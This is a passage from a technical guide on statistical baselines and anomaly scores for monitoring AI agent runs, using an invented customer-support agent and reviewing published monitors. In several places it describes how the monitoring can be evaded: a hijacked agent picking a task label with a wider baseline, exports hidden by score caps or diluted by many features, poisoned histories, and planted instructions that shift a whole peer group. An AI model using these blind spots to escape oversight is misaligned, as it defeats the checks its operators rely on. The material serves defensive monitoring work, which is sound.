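An extreme value in the baseline data inflates the standard deviation, which reduces its own z-score. Statisticians call this effect masking. It gets worse with two extreme values, because each also reduces the other's z-score. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example with eight values between 2.1 and 2.6 and two more at 8.2 and 8.3. The last two have z-scores of only 1.87 and 1.91.

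The robust z-score replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median:

robust z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

The constant puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score, because the MAD of a normal distribution is 0.6745 standard deviations. In the tool-call example, the median is 6. Four of the counts equal it, five are 1 away and one is 54 away, so the MAD is 1. The count of 60 has a robust z-score of 0.6745 × 54 / 1 = 36.4. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest investigating scores beyond 3.5.

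The limit of 2.85 no longer applies if the operators score a run before adding it to the history. Against the other nine counts alone, the count of 60 has an ordinary z-score of 69. But once it is in the history, it makes later unusual runs harder to detect with the ordinary z-score. A new run with 30 calls would then have an ordinary z-score of 1.1 and a robust one of 16.

The breakdown point measures this resistance as the largest share of the data that could be replaced with arbitrary values without driving the estimate to infinity. It is zero for the mean and standard deviation and close to 50 per cent for the median and MAD. However, the median and MAD are less precise when the data are clean and normal. The MAD then needs about 2.7 times as many runs as the standard deviation to estimate the spread equally well.

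Another option is to drop the idea of a typical distance and ask how a run ranks among past runs. This uses the empirical distribution, meaning the past values themselves, without assuming that they follow any particular curve:

p = (1 + number of past runs with a value of at least x) / (n + 1)

A small p means that few past runs reached this value. The method handles skewed data without adjustment, but it doesn't measure how far a value lies beyond the history. With 300 past runs, p cannot fall below 1/301. If none of them returned as many as 3,000 records, run A and a run that returned 3 million would both get p = 1/301. Ranks also need a long history, because a value that one normal run in 500 exceeds is hard to locate with fewer than 500 runs.

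Limits for unusual values can also be set from quartiles, which are found by rank, and the distance between them. Q1 is the value below which a quarter of the runs fall, and Q3 the value above which a quarter fall. A common rule marks anything above Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) or below Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1). For the ten tool-call counts, the quartiles are 5 and 7, so the upper limit is 10. The rule is for finding values to inspect. According to Iglewicz and Hoaglin, it marks at least one value in 52 per cent of samples of 100 values drawn entirely from a normal distribution. Replacing 1.5 with 3 reduces that to 0.3 per cent.

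### Logarithms and a minimum spread

Robust statistics protect against a few bad runs, but they don't fix skew. For example, suppose the base-10 logarithms of the ticket agent's record counts are normally distributed, with an invented mean of 1.5 and standard deviation of 0.4. The median is then 32 records, but a minority of large lookups raises the mean to 48 and the standard deviation to 56.

On this raw scale, about 1.9 per cent of normal runs have an ordinary z-score above 3, roughly 14 times as many as in a normal distribution. About 7 per cent have a robust z-score above 3.5, because the median and MAD largely ignore the long upper tail. A run that returned nothing, however, would have an ordinary z-score of only −0.9, so operators could not detect that the agent had stopped finding records.

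Taking logarithms first removes this skew. On a log scale, doubling from 10 records to 20 covers the same distance as doubling from 1,000 to 2,000. That suits sizes, durations and token counts, which tend to vary by multiples. Bai and colleagues found a long upper tail in token use, and Trivedi and Schmitt plot their token distributions on a log scale. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so operators usually compute log10(1 + x). This hardly changes the result for run A, and it gives a run with no records a z-score of (0 − 1.5) / 0.4 = −3.75.

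Logarithms don't suit every feature. They make little difference to a count that varies between 2 and 4. If a third of all runs return no records, the log values form two clumps, so operators can treat "returned any records" as a separate yes-or-no feature and build the log baseline only from the runs that returned records.

Tool calls can run into the same problem as the permission errors, a spread close to zero. If the agent makes exactly 6 calls for nearly every password reset, a run with 7 looks extraordinary. The MAD is more fragile here, because it is exactly zero whenever more than half the values are identical. The remedy is a floor, a minimum spread s₀ that the operators choose for each feature:

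z = (x − m) / max(s, s₀)

If every baseline run made 6 calls, the standard deviation is zero, so it needs a floor before z-scores can be calculated. With a floor of 1 call, a run with 7 calls has a z-score of 1 and a run with 10 has a z-score of 4. A floor of 0.000001 also avoids division by zero, but it gives the run with 7 calls a z-score of a million. A sensible floor is the smallest difference that would interest a person. Operators can also measure a floor by running the same task ten times and using the spread of the results, since the baseline's spread shouldn't be smaller than the agent's own variation on identical work.

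### Comparing like with like

A single baseline for all of an agent's work mixes the variation within each kind of task with the differences between kinds. Suppose half the ticket agent's 300 runs are password resets, with a mean of 4.5 tool calls, and half are billing disputes, with a mean of 7.5. If the standard deviation is 1.32 within each group, the whole history still has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. Run A made 10 calls, a z-score of 2 against the whole history. Against runs of the same kind, its z-score is 1.9 if it was a billing dispute and 4.2 if it was a password reset.

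Tasks can differ in spread as well as in mean. In Yagubyan's test, agents made 1.9 ± 0.7 calls on easy tasks and 3.0 ± 2.4 on hard ones. If the ± figures are standard deviations, as they appear to be, a run with 5 calls has a z-score of 4.4 among easy tasks and 0.8 among hard ones. Arguments also varied more on ambiguous tasks, where their similarity was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on clearly specified tasks.

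Research on coding agents suggests that the model, the programming language and the harness (the software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools) also matter. Bai and colleagues report that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a result in which the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses running the same model. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, found large differences between programming languages after controlling for problem difficulty.

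The way users write their requests can shift the baseline. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that cutting a full specification down to a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7 per cent. Experts' difficulty ratings are only a rough guide to token use. Bai and colleagues found a modest rank correlation between the two (0.32), and 6.7 per cent of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task of over an hour.

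Each condition added to the baseline leaves fewer runs for each estimate. If the ticket agent's 300 runs split evenly among six ticket types, each type has 50. Splitting each type evenly among five customer groups leaves 10 runs per group, and separating two agent versions leaves 5. Pooling reduces the data needed: each ticket type keeps its own mean, but all runs contribute to one standard deviation, calculated from each run's distance to the mean of its type. This works if runs vary by similar amounts within each type, which was not true of the hard and easy tasks in Yagubyan's test.

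A condition is probably worth adding only when it noticeably changes the mean or spread. A cluster of odd-looking but harmless runs often points to such a condition. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give the example of daily samples that turn out to be separate morning and afternoon groups.

The system should also read the condition before the run starts, from a source the agent can't alter. If the agent labels its own tickets, a hijacked agent can choose the type whose baseline has the widest spread. A separate baseline for each user has a similar weakness, because somebody who has always misused the agent will look normal against their own history.

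The agent version is nearly always worth recording, and it should cover the prompt, tools and permissions as well as the model. Even that may not be enough for an agent with memory. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that what an agent has retained from earlier work can change its behaviour while the recorded configuration stays the same. Their paper reviews testing practices and doesn't measure how often this happens.

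### How many runs are enough

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its error. For normal data with true standard deviation σ, the standard error of the mean is σ / √n, and that of the estimated standard deviation is approximately:

SE(s) ≈ σ / √[2(n − 1)]

The table applies these formulas to histories of three sizes. In the invented example, the true z-score for run A's tool calls is 2. The last column gives the range in which 95 per cent of estimates of that score would fall if only the standard deviation were uncertain.

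| Past runs | Error of the mean, as a share of σ | Error of the standard deviation | Estimated z-score of run A's tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 16% | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 7% | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| 500 | 4% | 3% | 1.9 to 2.1 |

With only 5 runs, as in the finest split above, the error of the standard deviation is about 35 per cent. With 20 runs, the same behaviour could still look unremarkable or fairly suspicious depending on which runs are in the history. By 100 runs the estimate is good enough for most purposes, and going from 100 to 500 runs improves it less than going from 20 to 100.

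These figures are optimistic for agents. Heavy tails make the standard deviation harder to estimate, which is another reason to take logarithms first. Runs may also depend on one another. Forty nearly identical tickets from one outage add much less information than 40 unrelated ones. Richard and colleagues warn that correlated errors make estimates look more certain than they are, and that the usual assumption of independent trials is weaker for agents.

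Advice on how many weeks of data to collect needs to be converted into a number of runs. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends two to four weeks of data before setting thresholds, because detectors with too little history produce false alarms. An agent that handles 20 tickets a day will have 280 to 560 runs by then, but one that prepares a daily report will have at most 28. Waiting at least two weeks is still sensible for a busy agent, since a thousand runs from one Monday don't show how the agent behaves at weekends.

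### Agents without a history

A new agent has no baseline, so its operators can borrow one from similar agents, check its behaviour against fixed rules, or leave some features unscored until they have more data.

Borrowing works best when it fades as the agent's own history grows. Shrinkage does this by taking a weighted average of the agent's own mean x̄ over n runs and the mean μ of a population of similar agents:

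estimate = w x̄ + (1 − w) μ,  w = n / (n + k),  k = σ² / τ²

Here σ is the standard deviation across runs of one agent, and τ is the standard deviation across the true means of different agents. If agents are very similar, τ is small and k is large, so the estimate for a new agent stays near the population mean for longer.

Suppose the ticket agent is new, σ is 2 calls, τ is 1 and similar agents average 8 calls, so k is 4. After 5 runs with a mean of 6, w is 5/9 and the estimate is 5/9 × 6 + 4/9 × 8 = 6.9. After 50 runs with the same mean, it is 6.1. The system should also widen the spread while the agent's mean is uncertain, using √[σ² + (1 − w)τ²] instead of σ. Run A's 10 calls would then have a z-score of 0.9 with no earlier runs, 1.5 after those 5 runs and close to 2 with a full history.

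Data from similar agents can also keep every tool from looking new when a new agent first uses it. Suppose similar agents use a search tool for 20 per cent of their calls, and the new agent hasn't used it in its first 10. Its raw frequency is zero. Adding 10 imaginary calls, 20 per cent of them searches, raises the estimate to (0 + 10 × 0.2) / (10 + 10) = 10 per cent. The surprisal of the first search is then 3.3 bits instead of infinite.

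One of the few measurements of cold start comes from *agentnorm*, a small open-source Python library whose developers reported the results themselves. The library keeps separate scores for data volume, the order of calls, access to other customers' data, unfamiliar tools and the number of calls per run. Its developers built baselines on one population of runs and then scored benign runs from a real agent outside that population, and every one of those benign runs raised an alert.

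The results for the separate scores are more useful than the total. The unfamiliar-tool check flagged every benign run, the call-volume check flagged 53.6 per cent, and the other three flagged none. The call-volume check already used a model that borrowed from the population, while the unfamiliar-tool check treated every tool the new agent used as suspicious because the agent had no history.

The developers then gave each score its own rule for new agents. The scores for data volume, order and tool choice now use data from the whole population of agents. The score for access to another customer's data needs no history, since the system can check directly whether the run was authorised to access it. The number of calls is not scored at first, because the average of a triage agent that makes 3 calls and a reporting agent that makes 40 is not a useful baseline for either. After these changes,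 none of the benign runs raised an alert.

Declining to score can leave attacks undetected. In a separate simulation with unseen agent versions, agentnorm detected none of 1,000 runs into which the developers had inserted bursts of repeated calls or extra copies of normal ones. It had switched off the checks on the number and order of calls, which normally catch these attacks, because the versions were new. (The documentation is inconsistent on this, as it elsewhere lists order among the borrowed quantities.) The evidence is also limited, because the attacks were generated and the tests on real traffic cover only one deployment and tens of runs. Still, the 100 per cent figure is easy to believe, because any check for unfamiliar behaviour will flag an agent whose behaviour is all unfamiliar.

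Suppressing alerts while an agent has too little history for a baseline is safer if the operators know about it. The alert system should report "not enough history" as a separate result, and strict permission rules should stay in place until the baseline is ready. This can happen often, because each new version of the agent may need a new baseline.

Even a little data from the agent itself helps a lot. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, researchers predicted token use on an unseen coding task. The typical error was 161 per cent without any measurements and 36 per cent after one trial run, which cost eleven cents. Before releasing the ticket agent, its operators could run it on a few hundred old tickets in a test environment where it can't contact customers or change their accounts. The resulting baseline would be imperfect, because the customers in old tickets can't respond to the agent's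 replies, but it would probably be better than one borrowed from other agents.

### Peer groups

Instead of only borrowing a baseline, some operators permanently share one across a peer group. Sharif's draft makes agreement with peers one part of its score, and SRI had already tried group profiles for computer programs in its Safeguard experiment. A shared baseline is useful for agents that run rarely, and for companies that start many copies of one agent, each too short-lived to build a history.

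Agents that share a baseline have to be similar in their work, tools and model. If each agent's runs have standard deviation σ and the agents' means have standard deviation τ, the shared baseline has a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²). With σ = 2 and τ = 3, that is 3.6 calls, so a run 4 calls above the group's mean gets a z-score of 1.1 instead of the 2 it would get if all the agents had the same mean. The agent with the highest normal count will also raise most of the false alarms. Agentnorm never pools agents with human users, even when both use the same tools, because their patterns of tool use differ too much.

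Agents in a peer group can also be compared with one another on the same day. If one of ten support agents suddenly reads far more records than the other nine, the difference stands out even in a busy week when all ten read more than usual. With baselines built from each agent's own past, all ten would trigger alerts that week, and most of those alerts would be pointless.

This comparison fails when the whole group changes together. A provider may update the model behind all ten agents, or an attacker may plant instructions in a document they all read. If every agent then doubles its record count, each one still matches its peers. Richard and colleagues describe this risk for agents that share a memory. A change in the memory can shift the behaviour of the whole group, and testing the agents one at a time may not reveal the shift.

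Operators should keep each agent's own history alongside the peer comparison, and track the group's median over time as a separate feature. They can't tell from a jump in the median whether the cause is an attack or a busy week, but they can tell that the agents have a common cause to investigate.

### Abnormal runs in the history

The ticket agent's operators consider their 300 past runs normal, but they probably haven't read them all. Suppose some of the runs were undetected exports of 3,000 records each, while the logarithms of the other runs' record counts are normal with the baseline's usual mean and standard deviation. The exports reduce the z-score of run A, which is exactly the kind of run the operators would want to detect:

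| Exports among the 300 past runs (invented) | Run A, ordinary z-score | Run A, robust z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

Robust statistics limit the damage but don't remove it, and they can't correct for abnormal runs that look ordinary on the feature in question. Iglewicz and Hoaglin describe a set of 20 measurements, four of which came from a wrongly adjusted instrument. Only one looked odd, a 17.64 among values between 7 and 8. Finding its cause exposed the other three. Similarly, operators who trace an export to a malicious document should search the history for every other run that opened that document.

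One way to find suspicious runs is the generalised extreme Studentized deviate test, described in NIST's *EXTREME STUDENTIZED DEVIATE TEST*. It removes the value furthest from the mean in standard deviations, recalculates the mean and standard deviation, and repeats, up to a maximum number of suspects that the user sets. Each distance has its own critical value, and the test marks as outliers all the values removed up to and including the last one whose distance exceeded its critical value.

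The example with 8.2 and 8.3 shows why the test continues after a value falls short of the critical value. At the usual 5 per cent level, the critical value for ten observations is 2.29, and 8.3 is only 1.91 standard deviations from the mean. Once 8.3 is removed, 8.2 is 2.65 standard deviations from the new mean, which exceeds the critical value of 2.22 for nine observations. The test therefore marks both as outliers. It assumes roughly normal data, so record and token counts need a log transformation first.

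Deleting every run the test marks would be a mistake. If operators remove all runs beyond two standard deviations from clean, normally distributed data, they lose about 5 per cent of the runs, and the estimated standard deviation shrinks by 12 per cent. Repeating this each month would shrink it further, and legitimate but unusual runs would raise more and more alerts. Trivedi and Schmitt dropped the 9.7 per cent of their runs that were more than 50 per cent away from the median for their task. That is reasonable for comparing averages, but a monitoring baseline has to represent unusual legitimate runs too.

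Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend recording every outlier, removing confirmed errors and keeping unexplained values. They also suggest running the analysis with and without the doubtful values. The ticket agent's operators can do this by scoring recent runs against both versions of the baseline. The doubtful runs don't matter much unless the alerts differ, in which case they are worth reading first.

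Operators also have to decide whether to include ordinary failed runs in the baseline. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of coding agents that repair bugs, found wider token distributions for failed repairs than for successful ones. Operators who want alerts when an agent stops working properly should leave failed runs out. Those mainly looking for attacks should include them, because otherwise every ticket too difficult for the agent may look like an intrusion.

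No statistic can correct for a history that was mostly bad from the start. If an attacker has influenced more than half of the runs, the median may describe the attacker's behaviour, and a run that returns to legitimate work will raise the alert. Operators then need a check from outside the agent's own history, such as a permission rule, a comparison with a peer group the attacker hasn't reached, or a person who reads a random sample of traces before the operators accept them as normal.

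## Combining the deviations into one score

Once the baseline exists, each run of the ticket agent has four z-scores, and the monitoring system must turn them into one anomaly score. Different rules can rank the same two runs in opposite order. Run A has z-scores of 2, 4.94, 0 and 0.5 for tool calls, records, distinct tools and tokens. Run B is a long but ordinary ticket from a customer with several problems. The agent made 11 calls, retrieved about 400 records, and used 6 distinct tools and 13,000 tokens, which gives z-scores of 2.5, 2.75, 3 and 2.5. (These figures are invented, like all the ticket agent's numbers.)

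A good score should rank run A above run B, because the ticket's length explains run B's deviations, while in run A almost nothing rose except the record count.

### The largest deviation

The simplest rule takes the largest z-score and ignores its sign:

score = max(|z₁|, |z₂|, …, |zₖ|)

Run A scores 4.94 and run B scores 3, which is the right order. The maximum suits misbehaviour that shows up in one feature, and an analyst can see immediately which feature caused the alert.

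Several moderate deviations never add up under this rule. If four independent features each had a z-score of 2.5, only about one normal run in 20,000 would deviate as much overall, but the maximum would still be 2.5, which about one normal run in 20 reaches. The rule also works only if a given z-score is equally surprising for every feature. The ticket agent's rare permission errors had z-scores of about 10, so one harmless error would outrank run A. Each extra feature also adds another chance of a large value by luck. With independent, normally distributed features, the score that 1 per cent of normal runs exceed rises from 3.0 for four features to 3.7 for 40.

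### Weighted sums

A weighted sum lets every feature count:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

With equal weights of 0.25, run A scores 1.9 and run B scores 2.7, which ranks them in the wrong order. If the operators give the record count a weight of 0.7 and each other feature 0.1, run A scores 3.7 and run B stays at 2.7. Choosing weights therefore means predicting which deviations will accompany harm, and the prediction can be wrong. With the new weights, for example, a run with a z-score of 10 for tool calls and 0 for everything else scores only 1.

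Builders of monitoring systems have often set such weights by judgement. *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) describes an older intrusion-detection system, Haystack, which gave each feature a weight from 0 to 9 for each of six types of computer abuse. For denial of service, the number of pages printed might get a 9 and password errors a lower weight. When a feature fell outside its normal range, Haystack added its weight for each type of abuse to the score for that type. Javitz and Valdes could not obtain the weights, so they couldn't tell how well the weights worked.

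The Agent Stability Index has the same weakness. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines 12 measures in four groups, each measure running from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable:

index = 0.30 × response consistency + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination between agents + 0.20 × behavioural boundaries

The value for each group is the average of its three measures. Rath set the weights by hand and flags drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. If an agent's tool use changes so completely that all three tool measures fall to 0 while all the other measures stay perfect, the index is exactly 0.75. This isn't below the threshold, so there is no alert.

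The evidence for the index is also weak, because Rath simulated all 847 workflows. Task success fell from 87.3 per cent in stable systems to 50.6 per cent in drifting ones, but that result depends on how Rath modelled drift. It doesn't show how often real agents drift or whether the index would detect it.

### Signed and absolute deviations

Adding signed z-scores lets deviations cancel. Suppose the ticket agent gets stuck in a loop and makes 12 calls but retrieves only 2 records. Its z-scores for calls and records are 3 and −3. If the other two features are average, the sum is 0, the same as for a run that is average on all four features.

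Absolute values or squares prevent this, but they also raise the score when a feature changes in a harmless direction. A run with fewer errors than usual is rarely a problem, so the operators can replace negative z-scores for that feature with 0 before combining the scores. They need to decide this separately for each feature, because fewer verification steps may well be a problem. The alert should still show the original signs, since "far too many records" and "far too few" call for different investigations.

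### The mean of squares and NIDES

Squaring the deviations removes their signs and gives large ones extra influence:

score = (z₁² + z₂² + … + zₖ²) / k

Run A scores 7.2 and run B 7.3, so this rule hardly distinguishes them. It treats the features as independent and equally important. If the k features are also normally distributed, the sum of their squares follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. For four features, 1 per cent of normal runs have a sum above 13.3, or a mean above 3.3, and both runs are well above that. But if each pair of features has a correlation of 0.8, about 5 per cent of normal runs exceed 3.3, because one long ticket raises all four features at once.

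SRI's NIDES used the mean of squares, but it didn't start from ordinary z-scores. Javitz and Valdes describe a calculation with three steps.

**Measure the difference, Q.** For a feature such as the files a user opens, NIDES compared each file's share of recent activity with its share over the longer term. If gₘ is the recent share of category m, fₘ its long-term share and Vₘ the approximate variance of gₘ, then:

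Q = Σ (gₘ − fₘ)² / Vₘ

NIDES sorted the values of numerical features, such as processor time, into 32 ranges and then applied the same formula. For bursts of activity, Q was a count of recent events, with events weighted less as they aged.

NIDES converted each Q to a value, S, that could be compared across features, because a Q of 20 might be routine for one feature and extraordinary for another. It kept a history of each feature's Q values and calculated how often Q had been at least as large as it was now. S was the number that the absolute value of a standard normal variable exceeds with the same probability. If 5 per cent of past values were at least as large, S was 1.96. If all of them were, S was 0. NIDES capped S at 4.

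The ticket agent's operators could treat its mix of tools this way. The chi-square statistic for its latest 20 runs was 20.1. If 3 of 300 past groups of runs had reached that value, the probability would be 1 per cent and S would be 2.58, whether or not the statistic followed its textbook distribution.

**Average the squares.** With n features, the final score was:

T² = (S₁² + S₂² + … + Sₙ²) / n

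NIDES calculated a new T² after every audit record, based mostly on the last few hundred records. Javitz and Valdes point out that NIDES's false-positive rate didn't depend on the features being independent, because it set its alert levels from past values of T². For the ticket agent, the same approach would correct the 5 per cent rate above but not the ranking, since run B would still score slightly higher than run A.

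Averaging also misses changes that affect only the relationship between features. Javitz and Valdes describe a user who always runs command *a* on file *b* and command *c* on file *d*. An intruder who swaps the files can still use each command and file as often as the user does, so T² stays normal. Javitz and Valdes considered treating each combination of command and file as its own category, but 100 commands and 1,000 files would make 100,000 categories, nearly all of them too rare to estimate.

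They had a good reason to use a sum of squares. The provably best test ranks patterns of behaviour by how much more common they are among intruders than among normal users, but it requires knowing how often intruders produce each pattern. They had too few examples of intrusions to know this, and didn't expect future intrusions to resemble the ones they had. Most agent operators are in a similar position. A sum of squares has some power against many kinds of change, though less against any particular kind than a test designed for it.

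### Caps and dilution

The limit of 4 in NIDES prevents one feature from dominating the score. A permission error with a z-score of 10 would add 100 / 4 = 25 to the ticket agent's mean of squares, more than three times run A's whole score. Capping the z-score at 4 reduces that contribution to 16 / 4 = 4.

The same cap reduces run A's score from 7.2 to 5.1 and leaves run B's at 7.3, so it makes the ranking worse. Every run with more than about 1,260 records also gets the same contribution from this feature, so an attacker who has reached the cap can take the rest of the table without raising the score. Caps make the most sense for features with unreliable z-scores, such as rare errors. For features that directly measure potential damage, the operators could set the cap much higher or add a fixed limit as a separate rule.

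Caps can also apply to groups of features. In *LLM as Detector*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a scoring program for tables of data. The program adds up three components, each with a fixed maximum: the deviations of single features, broken dependencies between features, and a Mahalanobis distance (explained below). The dependency component detects cases where a feature is abnormal but the features that normally drive it are not. Run A fits this pattern fairly well, because its record count was extreme and its call count was only moderately high. Nguyen and colleagues report better results than 15 other methods on 24 data sets, but none of these methods was scoring an AI agent's runs.

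Adding features can hide a deviation even without a cap. Suppose one feature has a z-score of 4.94 and every other feature has the average squared value for normal runs, which is 1:

| Independent features | Sum of squares | Sum that 1% of normal runs exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27.4 | 13.3 |
| 40 | 63.4 | 63.7 |
| 100 | 123.4 | 135.8 |

With 40 features, the run no longer exceeds the cutoff, although the export is as large as before, because the random variation of the other 39 features dilutes its effect on the score. The maximum is affected much less, as its cutoff rises only to 3.7. Operators who want to use many features can therefore calculate both scores, or first combine related features into a few groups.

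### Combining p-values

Some features don't have a meaningful z-score. The operators may know only that 2 per cent of normal runs had such an unusual sequence of calls. This share is a p-value, and two standard rules combine p-values from different features. Fisher's method adds their logarithms:

X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

For independent features, X follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom in normal runs. Stouffer's method converts each p-value back to a z-score, adds these and divides by the square root of their number:

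Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

For independent features, Z follows a standard normal distribution. If the operators count only unusually high values and take p-values from the normal distribution, run A's p-values are 0.023, 0.00000039, 0.5 and 0.31. Fisher's method gives run A a score of 40.8 and run B a score of 45.2, with a 1 per cent cutoff of 20.1. Stouffer's method gives 3.7 and 5.4, with a cutoff of 2.3. Both methods rank run B, the long ticket, as more suspicious.

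One tiny p-value can be enough for Fisher's method to raise an alert. Run A's record count alone contributes 29.5, but only if the normal distribution is accurate that far out, which 300 past runs can't confirm. If the operators use ranks instead, the smallest possible p-value is 1/301, which contributes 11.4. A run with more records than any past run, but exactly average on everything else, would then total only 15.6, and Fisher's method wouldn't raise an alert.

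Stouffer's method depends more on several features deviating together. One feature with a z-score of 4.94 and three average ones give a combined Z of 2.47, which exceeds the cutoff, but adding a fifth feature, also average, reduces it to 2.21, below the cutoff. The method is good at detecting small shifts across all of an agent's behaviour, but it is a poor choice for catching a single large export.

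Correlation between features causes problems for both. When all four features have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, about 10 per cent of normal runs exceed Stouffer's nominal 1 per cent cutoff. The operators can correct this by dividing the sum by 3.69 instead of 2, which gives run A a score of 2.0 and run B a score of 2.9. The corrected rule has the intended false alarm rate but still flags the wrong run, because it measures only how far the features have risen together.

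### Features that vary together

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features normally move together. If x is the list of a run's feature values, μ the list of their baseline means and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together, the squared distance is:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, is the equivalent for several features of dividing by the variance of one. A deviation counts for less in directions where normal runs vary a lot and for more in directions where they hardly vary.

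When every pair of features has the same correlation r, the formula simplifies to:

D² = [Σz² − r (Σz)² / (1 + (k − 1) r)] / (1 − r)

Here Σz² is the sum of the squared z-scores and (Σz)² is the square of their sum. For the ticket agent, with four features and r = 0.8:

Run A: D² = 5 × (28.65 − 0.2353 × 7.44²) ≈ 78

Run B: D² = 5 × (29.06 − 0.2353 × 10.75²) ≈ 9.4

Part of each distance comes from the average rise in the features, and the rest comes from the differences between their rises. Run B gets 8.5 from the average rise and 0.9 from the differences, while Run A gets 4.1 from the average rise and 74 from the differences. Run A's second number is so large because normal runs of this agent are often high on all four features or low on all four, but rarely combine a huge number of records with the usual number of tools.

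The table compares the rules. The first five cutoffs apply to independent features, and the last applies to features with known correlations. All assume normal distributions.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | 1% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Sum with equal weights of 0.25 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Mean of squares | 7.2 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Fisher | 40.8 | 45.2 | 20.1 |
| Stouffer | 3.7 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
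| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 78 | 9.4 | 13.3 |

The maximum ranks the runs correctly, though run B is right at its cutoff. The Mahalanobis distance separates them clearly. About 5 per cent of normal runs are at least as far from the mean as run B, which is reasonable for a mildly unusual ticket. The run that got stuck in a loop, whose signed z-scores added up to 0, has a squared distance of 90.

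The distance measures every run from one centre, so it works badly when normal runs form separate clusters. If an agent handles only very short and very long tasks, a run halfway between them may be unlike anything in the agent's history and still lie close to the overall mean. Separate baselines for different kinds of task avoid this.

Features that nearly duplicate each other can also trigger unwanted alerts. Suppose input tokens and total tokens have a correlation of 0.99, and a run has z-scores of 0.25 and −0.25 for them. Its squared distance is 12.5, above the 1 per cent cutoff of 9.2 for two features. Such a mismatch is rare, but nobody would want an alert about it when both values are only a quarter of a standard deviation from their means.

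*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) applies the distance to groups of measures. The monitor calculates z-scores for about 15 measures over a moving window and combines them into five scores: capability and efficiency, robustness, safety and ethics, interaction with people, and economic impact. One test compares each group's score with its own recent average. The other calculates the Mahalanobis distance of all five scores and flags a squared distance above 15.1, the 1 per cent cutoff for five variables. Grouping reduces the number of variances and covariances to estimate from 120 to 15, but averaging within a group can hide one extreme measure before the monitor calculates the distance.

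In simulations of agents that drifted from their goals, the full monitor took 5.6 seconds on average to detect the drift and had a false-positive rate of 0.9 per cent. The Mahalanobis test alone took 10.1 seconds, with a rate of 3.1 per cent, and fixed thresholds took 12.3 seconds, with a rate of 4.5 per cent. The full monitor's low rate is hard to explain, because in Shukla's description of the algorithm either test can raise a flag, so using both should produce at least as many false alarms as the Mahalanobis test alone. The thresholds may have differed between the comparisons, but Shukla doesn't say so.

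Another comparison in the same paper holds the detection rate at 95 per cent. The full monitor's false-positive rate was then 7.5 per cent, against 10.4 per cent for the Mahalanobis test and 18.6 per cent for fixed thresholds. Combining the tests still did better, but by a smaller margin. Shukla also had two people label anomalies in 8,400 events from a real office assistant, but gives no separate detection results for those events, so the advantage on real agents is unproven.

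### When the covariance is badly estimated

The ticket agent's operators must estimate the true correlations from past runs. With four features, they need to estimate 10 variances and covariances, while the 35 operational features of LumiMAS would require 630. The sample covariance matrix tends to overstate the variation in the directions where runs vary most and understate it where they vary least. Because the Mahalanobis distance divides by this variation, small errors where runs vary least can make ordinary runs look extreme. Unless there are more past runs than features, the matrix has no inverse and the distance can't be calculated.

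For normally distributed features, the size of the problem follows from a standard formula:

| Features | Past runs | Average D² of a new normal run | 1% cutoff | Normal runs above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 5.7 | 13.3 | 7% |
| 4 | 300 | 4.1 | 13.3 | 1% |
| 35 | 50 | 135 | 57.3 | 96% |
| 35 | 100 | 56 | 57.3 | 40% |
| 35 | 300 | 40 | 57.3 | 6% |

Three hundred runs are plenty for four features. With 35 features and 50 runs, almost every normal run would raise an alert. The operators might not notice this before deployment, because the 50 baseline runs were used to estimate the matrix and so have an average squared distance of only 34 from their own mean. To catch the problem, they have to test the score on runs they left out of the estimate.

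Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, apply shrinkage to the covariance matrix. They mix the sample matrix S with a much simpler one, which gives every feature the same variance and every pair a correlation of zero. skfolio, a Python library for investment portfolios, implements the mixture as:

Σ̂ = (1 − δ) S + δ m I

Here m is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and δ is a number between 0 and 1. Ledoit and Wolf's formula calculates δ from the data and gives a larger value when the sample covariance is noisier. If the features are z-scores, the mixture leaves their variances at 1 and multiplies every correlation by 1 − δ.

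For the two token counts with a correlation of 0.99, setting δ = 0.1 lowers the correlation to 0.891 and reduces the squared distance from the trivial mismatch between them from 12.5 to 1.1. The same δ changes run A's distance from 78 to 57 and run B's from 9.4 to 9.8, so the two distances remain far apart. Too much shrinkage discards useful information. At δ = 1, the distance becomes the plain sum of squares, and the two runs are almost tied again.

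Shrinkage doesn't protect against abnormal runs in the history. Suppose two features are unrelated in 99 runs, and one more run has a z-score of 10 on both. That single run produces a correlation of about 0.5. The distance would then treat a joint rise in the two features, the pattern of the bad run, as partly normal.

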